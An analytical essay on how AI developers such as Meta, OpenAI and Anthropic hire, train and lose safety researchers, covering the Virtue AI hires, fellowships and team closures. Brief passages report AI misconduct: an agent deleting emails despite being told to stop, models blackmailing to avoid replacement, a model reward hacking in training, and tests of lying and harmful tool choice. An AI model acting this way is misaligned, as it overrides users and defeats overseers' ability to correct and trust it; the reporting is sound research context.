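Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) broke the news on 25 June that Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the team were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs. Axios could not establish the terms. Meta explained the hires in an internal memo, saying that it was shipping AI to billions of people and building more capable agents, and that "keeping those systems safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational".

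Meta divided the founders between two managers. According to Axios, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, who ran FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab. People Matters later repeated this account, and Wallstreetcn also has Song reporting to Friedman. The main attraction of hiring a team is that its members already work well together, and the split put part of that at risk from the start. Meta may have had good reasons for it, since Koyejo's research could have suited FAIR.

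Song's job may have been broader than security. Her title was vice-president of AI research, and Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, presented Song's views on agents that do "economically valuable" work. She was already interested in such agents when she joined, and about two weeks earlier her Berkeley group had published Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of whether agents can do such work in a wide range of fields. Meta could use her interest in both security and agents, but more time on either would have left her less for the other.

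On 2 October, Gold reported that Meta was letting the Virtue AI recruits go. People Matters names all three founders among them. Gold's article says they stayed four months, but SBS News' *AI 안전 강화한다더니…메타, 영입 3개월 만에 전문가들 해고* says a little over three, which is probably closer, since Gold's article appeared only 99 days after Axios reported the hire. Axios did not say when the recruits' contracts began, so the exact length is uncertain.

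A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still working on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Stone's explanation is vague enough to cover anything from academics disliking product deadlines to a disagreement over who could delay a release. People Matters, SBS News and Asianet Newsable's *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires Just Four Months After Recruiting* all repeat it without quoting a founder. Li's only account so far is the hopeful one in Leiphone, from less than three weeks after the hire.

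SBS News hints at a dispute over safety. Song had recently joined research executives from major AI companies and other academics in signing a paper warning that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could lead to human extinction. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes calls for the industry to slow down and thinks each developer should set its own pace. Such a disagreement could have made working together unpleasant, but SBS News does not claim it caused the split.

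Meta was also a difficult place to settle in. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, because its leaders thought the division had become too bureaucratic, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). In April 2026 Meta announced 8,000 layoffs across the company and soon afterwards said it would reassign another 7,000 people, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. The Virtue AI team arrived about two months later. Besides that team, Meta was losing Andrew Tulloch. Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reported on 9 September that he had delayed his departure until Meta had launched its new Muse models and assistant.

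Newcomers to a company like this have to learn who makes decisions while the decision-makers keep changing. Cohen and Levinthal would expect such learning to take a good deal of time even in a stable firm. It seems unlikely that Meta could have absorbed much of what the team knew in only ninety-nine days.

### What may remain of Virtue AI

Reports of the hire and the split do not establish whether Virtue AI still operates, who maintains its tools, or what happened to its customers. The answers depend largely on terms neither side has published.

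If Meta took no licence and the company kept its code, the founders might be able to return and resume sales, provided enough engineers came back with them. Customers would need some persuading, since a bank that had to find another red teaming tool by August, after its supplier's founders left in June, would have little reason to switch back in October. If the company closed, or gave Meta exclusive rights to its technology, the team might have to write new tools from scratch.

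Meta will probably keep whatever the recruits produced there, because American employers generally own the work their employees do for them. That could include new tests for Meta's agents and perhaps a list of weaknesses the team had found. Meta may also still benefit from having been a customer. However, the tests will need updating, and the people best able to do that are leaving.

Those people can take their know-how almost anywhere. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, so an engineer there could join OpenAI or Anthropic the following week but couldn't take Meta's confidential documents. Song also has a professorship at Berkeley, which would make leaving Meta much easier for her than for a junior engineer who had given up a job at a start-up.

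Anthropic and OpenAI had used Virtue AI as an outside supplier, and were unlikely to keep showing unreleased models to people who worked for Meta. Li told Leiphone that internal red teams are good at finding problems throughout development, while external ones bring an independent view before important releases. By joining Meta, she and her colleagues gave up the external role, at least for the summer.

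### Scale AI and its safety lab

In June 2025, a year before the Virtue AI hire, Meta made a far larger deal that combined hiring with investment. It paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies labelled data and human feedback for training models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta with several colleagues and became its chief AI officer. Siegel Singh treats the deal as a reverse acqui-hire, although Meta, unlike most developers that hire a team, also gained a lasting stake in the company the recruits had left.

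OpenAI and Google, which was Scale's largest client, quickly stopped buying data from Scale because they feared that their private information would reach Meta, according to Siegel Singh. In July 2025 Scale laid off about 14 per cent of its employees.

Scale also had a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). The lab ranks models from different developers, partly on questions it keeps private so that nobody can train a model on the answers. Scale and the non-profit Center for AI Safety had jointly produced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and MASK, a test of honesty. MASK first asks a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, for example by having it write publicity for a company with something to hide, and counts a lie if the model contradicts its belief.

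Summer Yue, who had led the lab, also went to Meta, where she became director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She still held that post in February 2026, about eight months after the deal, when she described how an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. This is good evidence that one person stayed in alignment work at Meta, but little evidence of how much of SEAL's methods she was able to bring with her or whether Meta's engineers adopted them.

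Scale continued her work after she left. In September 2025 it released SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can solve long programming tasks. OpenAI recommended the benchmark to other developers in February 2026, even though it had stopped buying Scale's data. In October 2025 Scale and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete. In November 2025 Scale researchers and their colleagues released PropensityBench, which puts a model under pressure, such as a tight deadline, and records whether it chooses a harmful tool when a safe one is available.

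Scale kept a working evaluation group after its leader left. It is less certain that Scale's safety research held up as well, because SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index mainly measure models' capabilities. Scale's rankings also have the same weakness as Promptfoo under OpenAI, since Meta owns nearly half of Scale, which compares Meta's models with those of its rivals.

### Why one group stayed longer

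Yue's former chief executive ran Meta's AI work and already knew what she could do, an advantage the Virtue AI founders lacked. Li, Song and Koyejo had dealt with Meta as a supplier, so Meta knew their product, but a supplier relationship is a poor guide to how people will get on as colleagues. Unlike a supplier, an employee who refuses a bad request has to keep working alongside the person who made it.

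The size of the deals may have mattered too. After spending $14.3 billion, Meta's managers had strong reason to make Wang's group succeed. They probably spent far less on the Virtue AI team, and could let it go without having to explain a large loss to shareholders. If the recruits had valuable unvested shares, letting them go early could have saved Meta money, though their contract terms are not public.

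These explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to show which is right. Both involve Meta in a turbulent period, so how long the teams stayed may reflect conditions there rather than the way they were hired. A similar team might have stayed for years at Google DeepMind or left Anthropic just as quickly. Records of many such hires at several developers would be needed to find out how often teams stay and how their retention compares with that of acquired staff.

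High-profile deals are also an unrepresentative sample. Journalists noticed when Meta let go of Dawn Song, but they would be much less likely to notice whether five unknown engineers hired from a red teaming start-up all stayed for three years or left within months.

The Virtue AI case shows that a developer can hire a strong team whose tools it has already used, give its leaders senior posts and still part with them within about a hundred days. Scale's experience is more encouraging for the organisation that loses people, because its lab kept enough staff and money to continue publishing. Carrying on is much harder for a start-up that loses three founders and part of its team at once, particularly if customers were paying for the founders' judgement as well as the software.

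## Hiring safety researchers one by one

Most of the alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic probably joined one at a time. Some had worked on safety for years elsewhere, and others were newcomers prepared by a training programme.

### Where recruits come from and how developers choose them

Rival developers are an obvious source of hires because their staff have experience testing models in the weeks before a launch. Staff at nonprofit research groups such as METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, have tested models from several developers. Universities supply doctoral students and sometimes professors. In a 2024 survey by MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, one former participant was about to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic team working on model organisms. Researchers deliberately train these models to misbehave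 so that they can study how the misbehaviour arises.

Government AI institutes lose people to developers too. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and then joined Anthropic, though to work on beneficial uses of AI rather than safety research.

A developer can advertise a post, ask its staff to recommend someone, or try a person out through a fellowship. An advertisement reaches the most people, but a recommendation seems to count for more. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* draws on 23 interviews from late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. An organisation short of supervisors can't take on a recruit who needs a lot of help, so it looks for someone a trusted colleague has already worked with. A professor's praise tells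 an employer little, because every professor praises their students. The interviews provide impressions rather than statistics, and MATS runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships matter. But the explanation is plausible, since it is hard to judge from a CV whether someone can choose a good research question.

Interviewees also described two kinds of safety job at frontier developers. Researchers try out new safety ideas, and implementation engineers build the successful ones into products. An engineer who makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often must also check that it still writes good code and follows ordinary instructions. Developers mostly fill implementation jobs with their existing engineers, who know the company's systems. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of getting a research job, particularly if they have a specific skill such as evaluating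 language models.

### Fellowships as a trial period

A fellowship pays someone to do research under a mentor for a few months. If the mentor works for an AI developer, the developer sees how the fellow handles a failed experiment before deciding whether to offer them a job. Some of the people MATS interviewed thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

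MATS is the largest of these programmes for technical safety work, according to its co-director Ryan Kidd. It lasts 12 weeks and brings in mentors from developers, nonprofits and government institutes. For its next round, in early 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing. More than 80 per cent of fellows who apply for an extension of six to twelve months get one, at $7,680 a month.

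MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's analysis of its selection process. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the rest. About 600 reached the final stage, and mentors then ranked those who had applied to work with them. MATS made about 120 offers.

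Anthropic began its own programme with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, which it planned to run for six months. The current version lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. The University of Chicago's notice for students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*, lists pay of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Anthropic's mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them. Applicants don't need a PhD or earlier experience in machine learning.

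Anthropic reports that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts later worked full-time on safety at the company. If most of the 200 fellows have finished, that is roughly 60 or 70 people, nearly three times Promptfoo's staff when OpenAI agreed to buy it. Few recorded acquisitions or team hires have brought a developer that many safety researchers.

The OpenAI Safety Fellowship is much newer. OpenAI (2026) announced it in April as a pilot. The first fellows started on 14 September and will finish on 5 February 2027. OpenAI did not say how many places there would be. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) gives the pay as $3,850 a week, the same as Anthropic's, and reports that applicants go through technical tests and interviews with mentors. OpenAI also asks for references. It is too early to know how many fellows OpenAI will hire.

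Another programme, the Astra Fellowship, is run by Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley where OpenAI's fellows can also work. It pays $8,400 a month. A recruitment notice, *Astra fellowship apply by May 3rd*, claims that 80 per cent of the first cohort found full-time jobs in AI safety, but does not give the cohort's size or name the employers.

| Programme | Places | Length | Pay | Reported outcome | Basis of the figure |
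|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 in summer 2026 | 12 weeks, often extended | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security | MATS's own count, with no method stated |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | More than 200 since early 2025 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Over 35% joined Anthropic | Anthropic's own count |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Not published | Nearly 5 months | $3,850 a week | None yet | First fellows still in the programme |
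| Astra Fellowship | Not published | 5 months | $8,400 a month | 80% of first cohort took full-time safety jobs | Claim in a recruitment notice |

OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's mainly use open models and public interfaces. A mentor can therefore see whether a fellow designs good experiments, but not whether they could work with the code behind Claude or ChatGPT. This fits the interviewees' remark that developers prefer insiders for implementation jobs.

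### How good the MATS figures are

The 75 per cent is lower than an earlier figure. A MATS notice for the summer 2026 programme said 80 per cent of those who had finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. The figure may have fallen because recent graduates are still looking for work, or because the field can't create jobs as fast as MATS trains people.

The 2024 survey is older, but MATS explained it better. MATS surveyed everyone from its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 49 per cent had a job or internship in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, which adds up to the 78 per cent that MATS reported. People who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it, so the true figure could easily be well below 78 per cent. On the extreme assumption that no non-respondents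 were working on alignment, it would be about 36 per cent (0.46 × 0.78).

Independent research can be an insecure career, as many independent researchers live on short grants. One respondent, who had been applying for safety jobs for years, found the grants too stressful to continue with. MATS found that 61 per cent of participants who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the programme, and 33 per cent were pursuing independent research.

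One respondent in 2024, or 1.4 per cent, reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work to make models more powerful. MATS disclosed that two more people doing such work had replied after it compiled its statistics. It calculated that including them would raise the share to 4.1 per cent, but thought that figure misleading because other late replies were also missing.

None of these surveys can show what MATS itself achieved. MATS rejects about 95 per cent of applicants, so the people it accepts might well have found safety jobs anyway, and it has not published a comparison with applicants it narrowly rejected. In its 2025 survey of 123 former participants, 32 credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Satisfied alumni tend to answer such surveys, and even they thought the endorsement from MATS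 and its mentors mattered about as much as what they learned.

### Senior moves between OpenAI and Anthropic

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which OpenAI dissolved after both leaders left in May 2024. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* recalls his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic before the end of May and planned to continue much the same research there, including work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise models that are better than they are at a task. Anthropic has since used his endorsement in advertising to attract recruits to its fellowship.

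Andrea Vallone followed Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic in January 2026, joining the alignment team to work under him. At OpenAI she had led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people who show signs of mental distress or become emotionally dependent on it. Her research was closer to everyday product behavior than Leike's, but it was still alignment work because nobody had settled what the model should do in such conversations.

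Soon afterwards, OpenAI hired from Anthropic, a close rival. In late December 2025 it publicly advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead its work on measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. It offered $555,000 a year plus shares, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, warned that the job would be stressful. In February 2026 he announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, would take it.

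A grievance can make a researcher willing to leave, as it did with Leike, but a developer must also offer a job the person wants. Anthropic let Leike continue his research, and OpenAI offered Scandinaro responsibility for a whole function. As with team hires, the press mostly covers well-known people, so these three cases don't show how often junior evaluators change employer.

### What one person can take along

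A recruit can freely bring skill, judgement and anything already published. In December 2023, for example, Leike and his OpenAI colleagues published a paper on weak-to-strong generalisation, along with code. The paper examines whether a strong model can learn to do a task well from a weaker model's flawed answers. Because this work was public, Leike could continue that research at Anthropic without revealing anything OpenAI had kept private.

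He couldn't take OpenAI's unpublished results, internal code, model weights or plans for future models. Employment contracts normally forbid this, and trade secret law forbids it even where a contract is vague. The duty of confidentiality continues after the person leaves.

Failed experiments are harder to classify. American courts have sometimes treated knowledge of what doesn't work as a trade secret, since it can save a competitor from an expensive mistake. A researcher might have learned at her last job that a monitoring method misses half of all sabotage attempts. She may break the law by telling her new colleagues, but if she doesn't, they may take months to find out or release a model that relies on the method. She can steer them towards other methods she believes in, but even that is risky if her reasons come from her former employer's data.

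The law makes exceptions for reporting wrongdoing. Federal law protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A California law in force since January 2026 also forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. Neither law protects a recruit who tells a competitor that a former employer's safeguard failed.

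Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, as well as to keep its information confidential. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it, the same month Leike left.

Fellows can take much more with them to a new employer, because their programmes expect them to publish. Over 65 per cent of Anthropic's fellows have published. A fellow who has worked on open models can take the whole project, including the failed experiments, unless Anthropic has told them something in confidence.

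### Pay

Fellowships can be compared fairly directly because fellows do similar research at a similar career stage. Over a full year, $3,850 a week would come to about $200,000. On the same basis, Astra pays about $101,000 and MATS about $77,000, although MATS also covers housing and meals. The developers therefore pay beginners two to two and a half times as much as the nonprofits. Anthropic's British fellows get £2,310 a week, or about £120,000 over a year.

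Anthropic fellows' pay is high by government standards. The UK's AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at between £65,000 and £145,000, depending on seniority, so a fellow was earning at the rate of a fairly senior civil servant in the same field. In the United States, most federal salaries could not exceed about $195,000 that year. An experienced tester at the government's AI institute might earn no more than a fellow, though the tester would have a pension and a permanent job rather than a four-month position.

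Independent groups pay more than governments but usually less than developers. Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, advertised research posts in 2025 at roughly £100,000 to £200,000. Anthropic advertised posts for interpretability researchers that year at about $315,000 to $560,000. These ranges do not include shares, which nonprofits and governments cannot offer and which have become very valuable at Anthropic and OpenAI. The cost of living in San Francisco explains only part of the difference.

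Money is evidently not the only motive. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. But they had already chosen the programme, and probably few of them had a mortgage or school fees to pay. A government institute has a harder task keeping a 40-year-old team leader.

### Whether hiring by developers drains the field

People who encourage safety researchers to join developers argue that developers have the important models and computing power. Kidd partly agrees. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he points out that interpretability researchers do excellent work on open models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, which are about as capable as frontier models were a little earlier. He thinks some other questions require stronger models. For instance, a study of whether a weak model can supervise a strong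 one needs a model strong enough to misbehave without being caught.

The fellows' results suggest that employment matters less for doing the research than for getting it used. In one project, fellows put 16 frontier models from several developers into simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Public access to the models was probably enough for this work. Another fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals, using only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes this method as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections it applies to its more dangerous models. An outsider could have invented the method, but only Anthropic could add it to those safeguards, and it was more likely to do so when one of its own researchers had supervised the work.

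Critics of this hiring fear that developers take people whom independent groups need. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues for creating more organisations and says there is a shortage of places. Applications for MATS fellowships were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of 1.25. A commenter with long experience of judging grant applications replied that "scaling of the field" mostly sends talent to frontier developers. The commenter also thought that recent MATS fellows were good at machine learning but much less interested in catastrophic risk than the early ones, and attributed this to the richest employers wanting machine-learning skill.

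Kidd rejected the claim about fellows' understanding of risk and said that tests and mentors' ratings showed steadily better technical ability. But he agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about the ability to carry out research. The two therefore largely agree on what has changed but disagree on whether the change is good. The answer depends on whether the field is short of people to run experiments or people who can tell which experiments are worth running. The hiring managers MATS interviewed currently wanted people to run experiments, but most of the technical organisations expected those who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments.

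The available staffing data suggest that frontier developers are not drawing away a large share of junior safety researchers. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80 per cent were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When asked, Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent, around 30 people, worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. MATS's 2025 count of its own alumni supports the same conclusion. About a third were doing safety work at nonprofits and about a quarter at companies, which included start-ups as well as frontier developers.

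Clay's figures are rough. He judged quickly, with some help from AI tools and without a fixed definition of safety work, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Several of the nine programmes also prepare people for policy work or journalism, which lowers the share who go to developers. His 4.5 per cent excludes everyone on a developer's safety team, though a nonprofit might have wanted to hire them.

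Some defenders of the training programmes argue that it is tolerable even if some trainees go into capabilities work, because the safety field is so much smaller. If 5,000 people worked on capabilities and 500 on safety, adding 100 to each would reduce the ratio from 10 to 1 to 8.5 to 1. This argument works only if the ratio is what matters. It will not reassure anyone who thinks the extra 100 capabilities researchers would bring dangerous models closer, leaving less time to make them safe.

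The drain could be more serious among senior researchers, but data on them are thin. If a nonprofit loses someone who supervises four juniors, it may have to stop hiring juniors until it finds a replacement, even if it has the money to pay them. Surveys of fellows don't capture these losses. But senior people also leave developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of the UK institute. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also mentor MATS fellows, who may then work elsewhere. Nobody has published a count showing whether independent groups gain or lose overall.

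Hiring safety researchers may also make a race to build powerful AI look more responsible than it is. OpenAI announced its fellowship as the journalist Ronan Farrow was publishing an investigation of the company, and Farrow drew attention to the timing. The Next Web reports that when he and a colleague had asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Critics could reasonably see the fellowship as a way to repair OpenAI's reputation. It could also be a sincere attempt to rebuild safety research that the company had let go. The number of fellows OpenAI eventually hires for safety work will be better evidence of its motives than the timing of the announcement.

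A well-known recruit can withdraw that credibility by leaving, as Leike did, and his criticism probably carried more weight because he had worked at OpenAI. The commenter's more troubling charge is that safety researchers at developers come under pressure to understate the risks. Outsiders can't test this with staffing figures. They also can't tell much from employees' silence, because employees with valuable shares and a duty of confidentiality have reasons to stay quiet even if they disagree with their employer.

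## Building safety teams inside the company

A developer that has hired good safety researchers still has to give them what they need to work as a team: a leader, enough colleagues, computing power, access to unreleased models, and some authority over training or release.

### What an internal team needs

The leader of a safety team chooses its research questions, but also has to win resources from other executives, who usually want the same chips and engineers for the next product. An excellent researcher may be bad at this or have no time for it. Anthropic's 2024 job posting *Team Manager, Interpretability* describes handling every part of leading a larger team as too much for one person. The company prefers to pair a technical lead with a manager who looks after people and projects.

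Headcount matters because the workload is uneven. A team of three can study one question well, but before the company releases a model, all three may have to stop their research for a month to test it.

Researchers without computing power can develop theories and test them on small models, but they can't find out whether a method that works on a small model also works on the company's largest one, which is often what the company most needs to know.

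A safety team needs access to a model before its release, with enough time to test it. If the team first sees the model after release, it can only explain problems that it might have prevented. OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before the launch in May 2024, according to sources who spoke to Fortune (2024). If a test reveals a serious problem on the eighth day, the company has to delay the launch or release the model anyway.

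A team can have all of this and still achieve little if nobody has to act on its findings. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model was learning to earn rewards without completing its tasks. It had begun, for example, to write notes to a "reviewer" in its code even when nobody had mentioned one. In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, for about a month. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and reinstated those only after repairing them. Anthropic was evidently willing to lose training time over a safety finding, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) does not specify who made these decisions, so they don't prove that a safety team there can stop a training run by itself.

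### The Superalignment team at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike said in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined, so the new team was partly a reorganisation of existing staff.

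The pledge was ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating the computing power "over the next four years", but one person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody ever explained how to calculate the share. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team might have expected 20 units a year, or 5 units a year for four years, or one or two units a year followed by a large amount in the last year. All of these readings exclude chips secured later, so the team's share of the company's total would have shrunk as OpenAI grew.

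The team received nothing close to 20 per cent on any of these readings, according to about half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn. Its computing power came from the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OODA Loop summarised a similar account that a member of the team gave to the press that month, although this person may also have been one of Kahn's sources.

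A 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the same total, it is far below the amount in either of the first two readings. It would fit the third, but OpenAI closed the team before any large final amount was due.

The team's best-known paper, on weak-to-strong generalisation, came out in December 2023. In one experiment, the researchers had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, which was much better than the weaker model but worse than it could have done with correct labels. The same month, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research on the problem. One of Kahn's sources said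 that the team had lacked the computing power to pursue its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. Sutskever never came back to work, but he did not formally leave until the following May. Kahn's sources said that without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to win an argument about computing power.

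Five of those sources said the shortage worsened after the board crisis, while another said the team had faced it from the beginning. Both could be true. If the team was already short in the summer of 2023, having a co-founder in charge was not enough to get it what OpenAI had publicly promised.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the work into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach, which relied more on testing the models OpenAI was developing and quickly feeding the results back into the work, and less on theories about how to make much more powerful models safe.

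Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, rejected the idea that the team had become unnecessary. Sutskever and Leike were leading AI researchers who could easily have moved to well-paid work on model capabilities, so they had no need to exaggerate a danger to keep a job. Salib concluded that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. His argument is convincing evidence that the two leaders thought the work was important and unfinished, as they clearly did, but it is less convincing about the company, because executives could have believed in the danger and still doubted that this research would reduce it. Even so, they apparently never funded what they had publicly promised.

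Later in 2024 Altman reaffirmed the pledge, this time as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. This version is much easier to keep, because OpenAI could count the testing and monitoring it has to do for every product without restoring any of the research the Superalignment team had wanted to do.

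### Where the people and projects went

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities, according to a Verge article reproduced on techyes. By August 2024, Schulman had also left for Anthropic, where Leike already worked. That month, Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had left, including Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. In October, Fortune wrote that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. The estimate apparently comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI's governance staff that April, so it is a critic's informed guess rather than a company figure. It also includes people who were never on the Superalignment team.

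OpenAI published some of the team's work after the team disbanded. A study released in June 2024, which Sutskever, Leike and Wu helped write, identified 16 million recurring patterns in GPT-4's internal activity.

The Superalignment team's central project continued at Anthropic, a competitor, after OpenAI had paid for the early work. Before the team existed, Leike's group at OpenAI planned to train AI systems to do alignment research, and Superalignment made this its main goal. In 2026 Leike and Kirchner were among the researchers who built such a system at Anthropic. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents set to work on weak-to-strong generalisation outperformed human researchers.

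### OpenAI's later closures

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left to do policy research independently and publish with fewer constraints. OpenAI moved his staff to other teams.

OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and transferred the team's seven employees, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that February. The team had existed only since September 2024. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reports that he described the new job as helping to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company attributed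 the change to routine reorganisation.

Despite its name, OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may not have done much alignment research. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted OpenAI's description of the team as working to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But another version of the same TechCrunch article, quoted by Ftrain, said the team explained the company's mission to the public and to employees. Seven people could hardly have done both on any scale. If the second description is closer, OpenAI lost much less safety capability by disbanding this team than by closing Superalignment.

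All three teams closed when their leaders left or changed jobs, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff elsewhere. Transferred researchers may well continue to do useful safety work, but a new manager sets their priorities, and they no longer work alongside colleagues on the same question. OpenAI has also recruited for other safety jobs, including Head of Preparedness, so these closures do not show the total size of its safety staff.

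### The interpretability team at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability research also began at OpenAI. Chris Olah led a project there called Circuits, which studied how small groups of connected units inside a neural network perform particular tasks, such as recognising a curve in an image. The team published its results in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. Olah then co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI employees, and his new group's first paper, in December 2021, applied similar ideas to small language models. The group says on its website, Transformer Circuits Thread, that its work builds heavily on the Distill articles.

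The founders brought these published results and the know-how of the people who had produced them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the parts of a neural network. Amodei had worked at Google and OpenAI himself, and he warns that his history of the field reflects what he happened to see there.

By April 2024 Anthropic's team had 17 members and three main groups. The team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time posts worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings, so Anthropic employed about a third of the people in the field. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also reports that the team hired ten people in 2023 and continued hiring in 2024, so most of its members had joined recently.

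Anthropic's researchers soon needed more engineers. In October 2023 they used dictionary learning, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, on a very small model. By May 2024 they had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model customers were using. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes the technical problems of moving to much larger models.

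The team also had a way to influence how Anthropic designs models. In 2024 it started a working group on designs that would be easier to interpret, with members from both Interpretability and Pretraining, the team that carries out the first and largest stage of a model's training. An outside interpretability group can suggest a better design but can't take part in the developer's decision.

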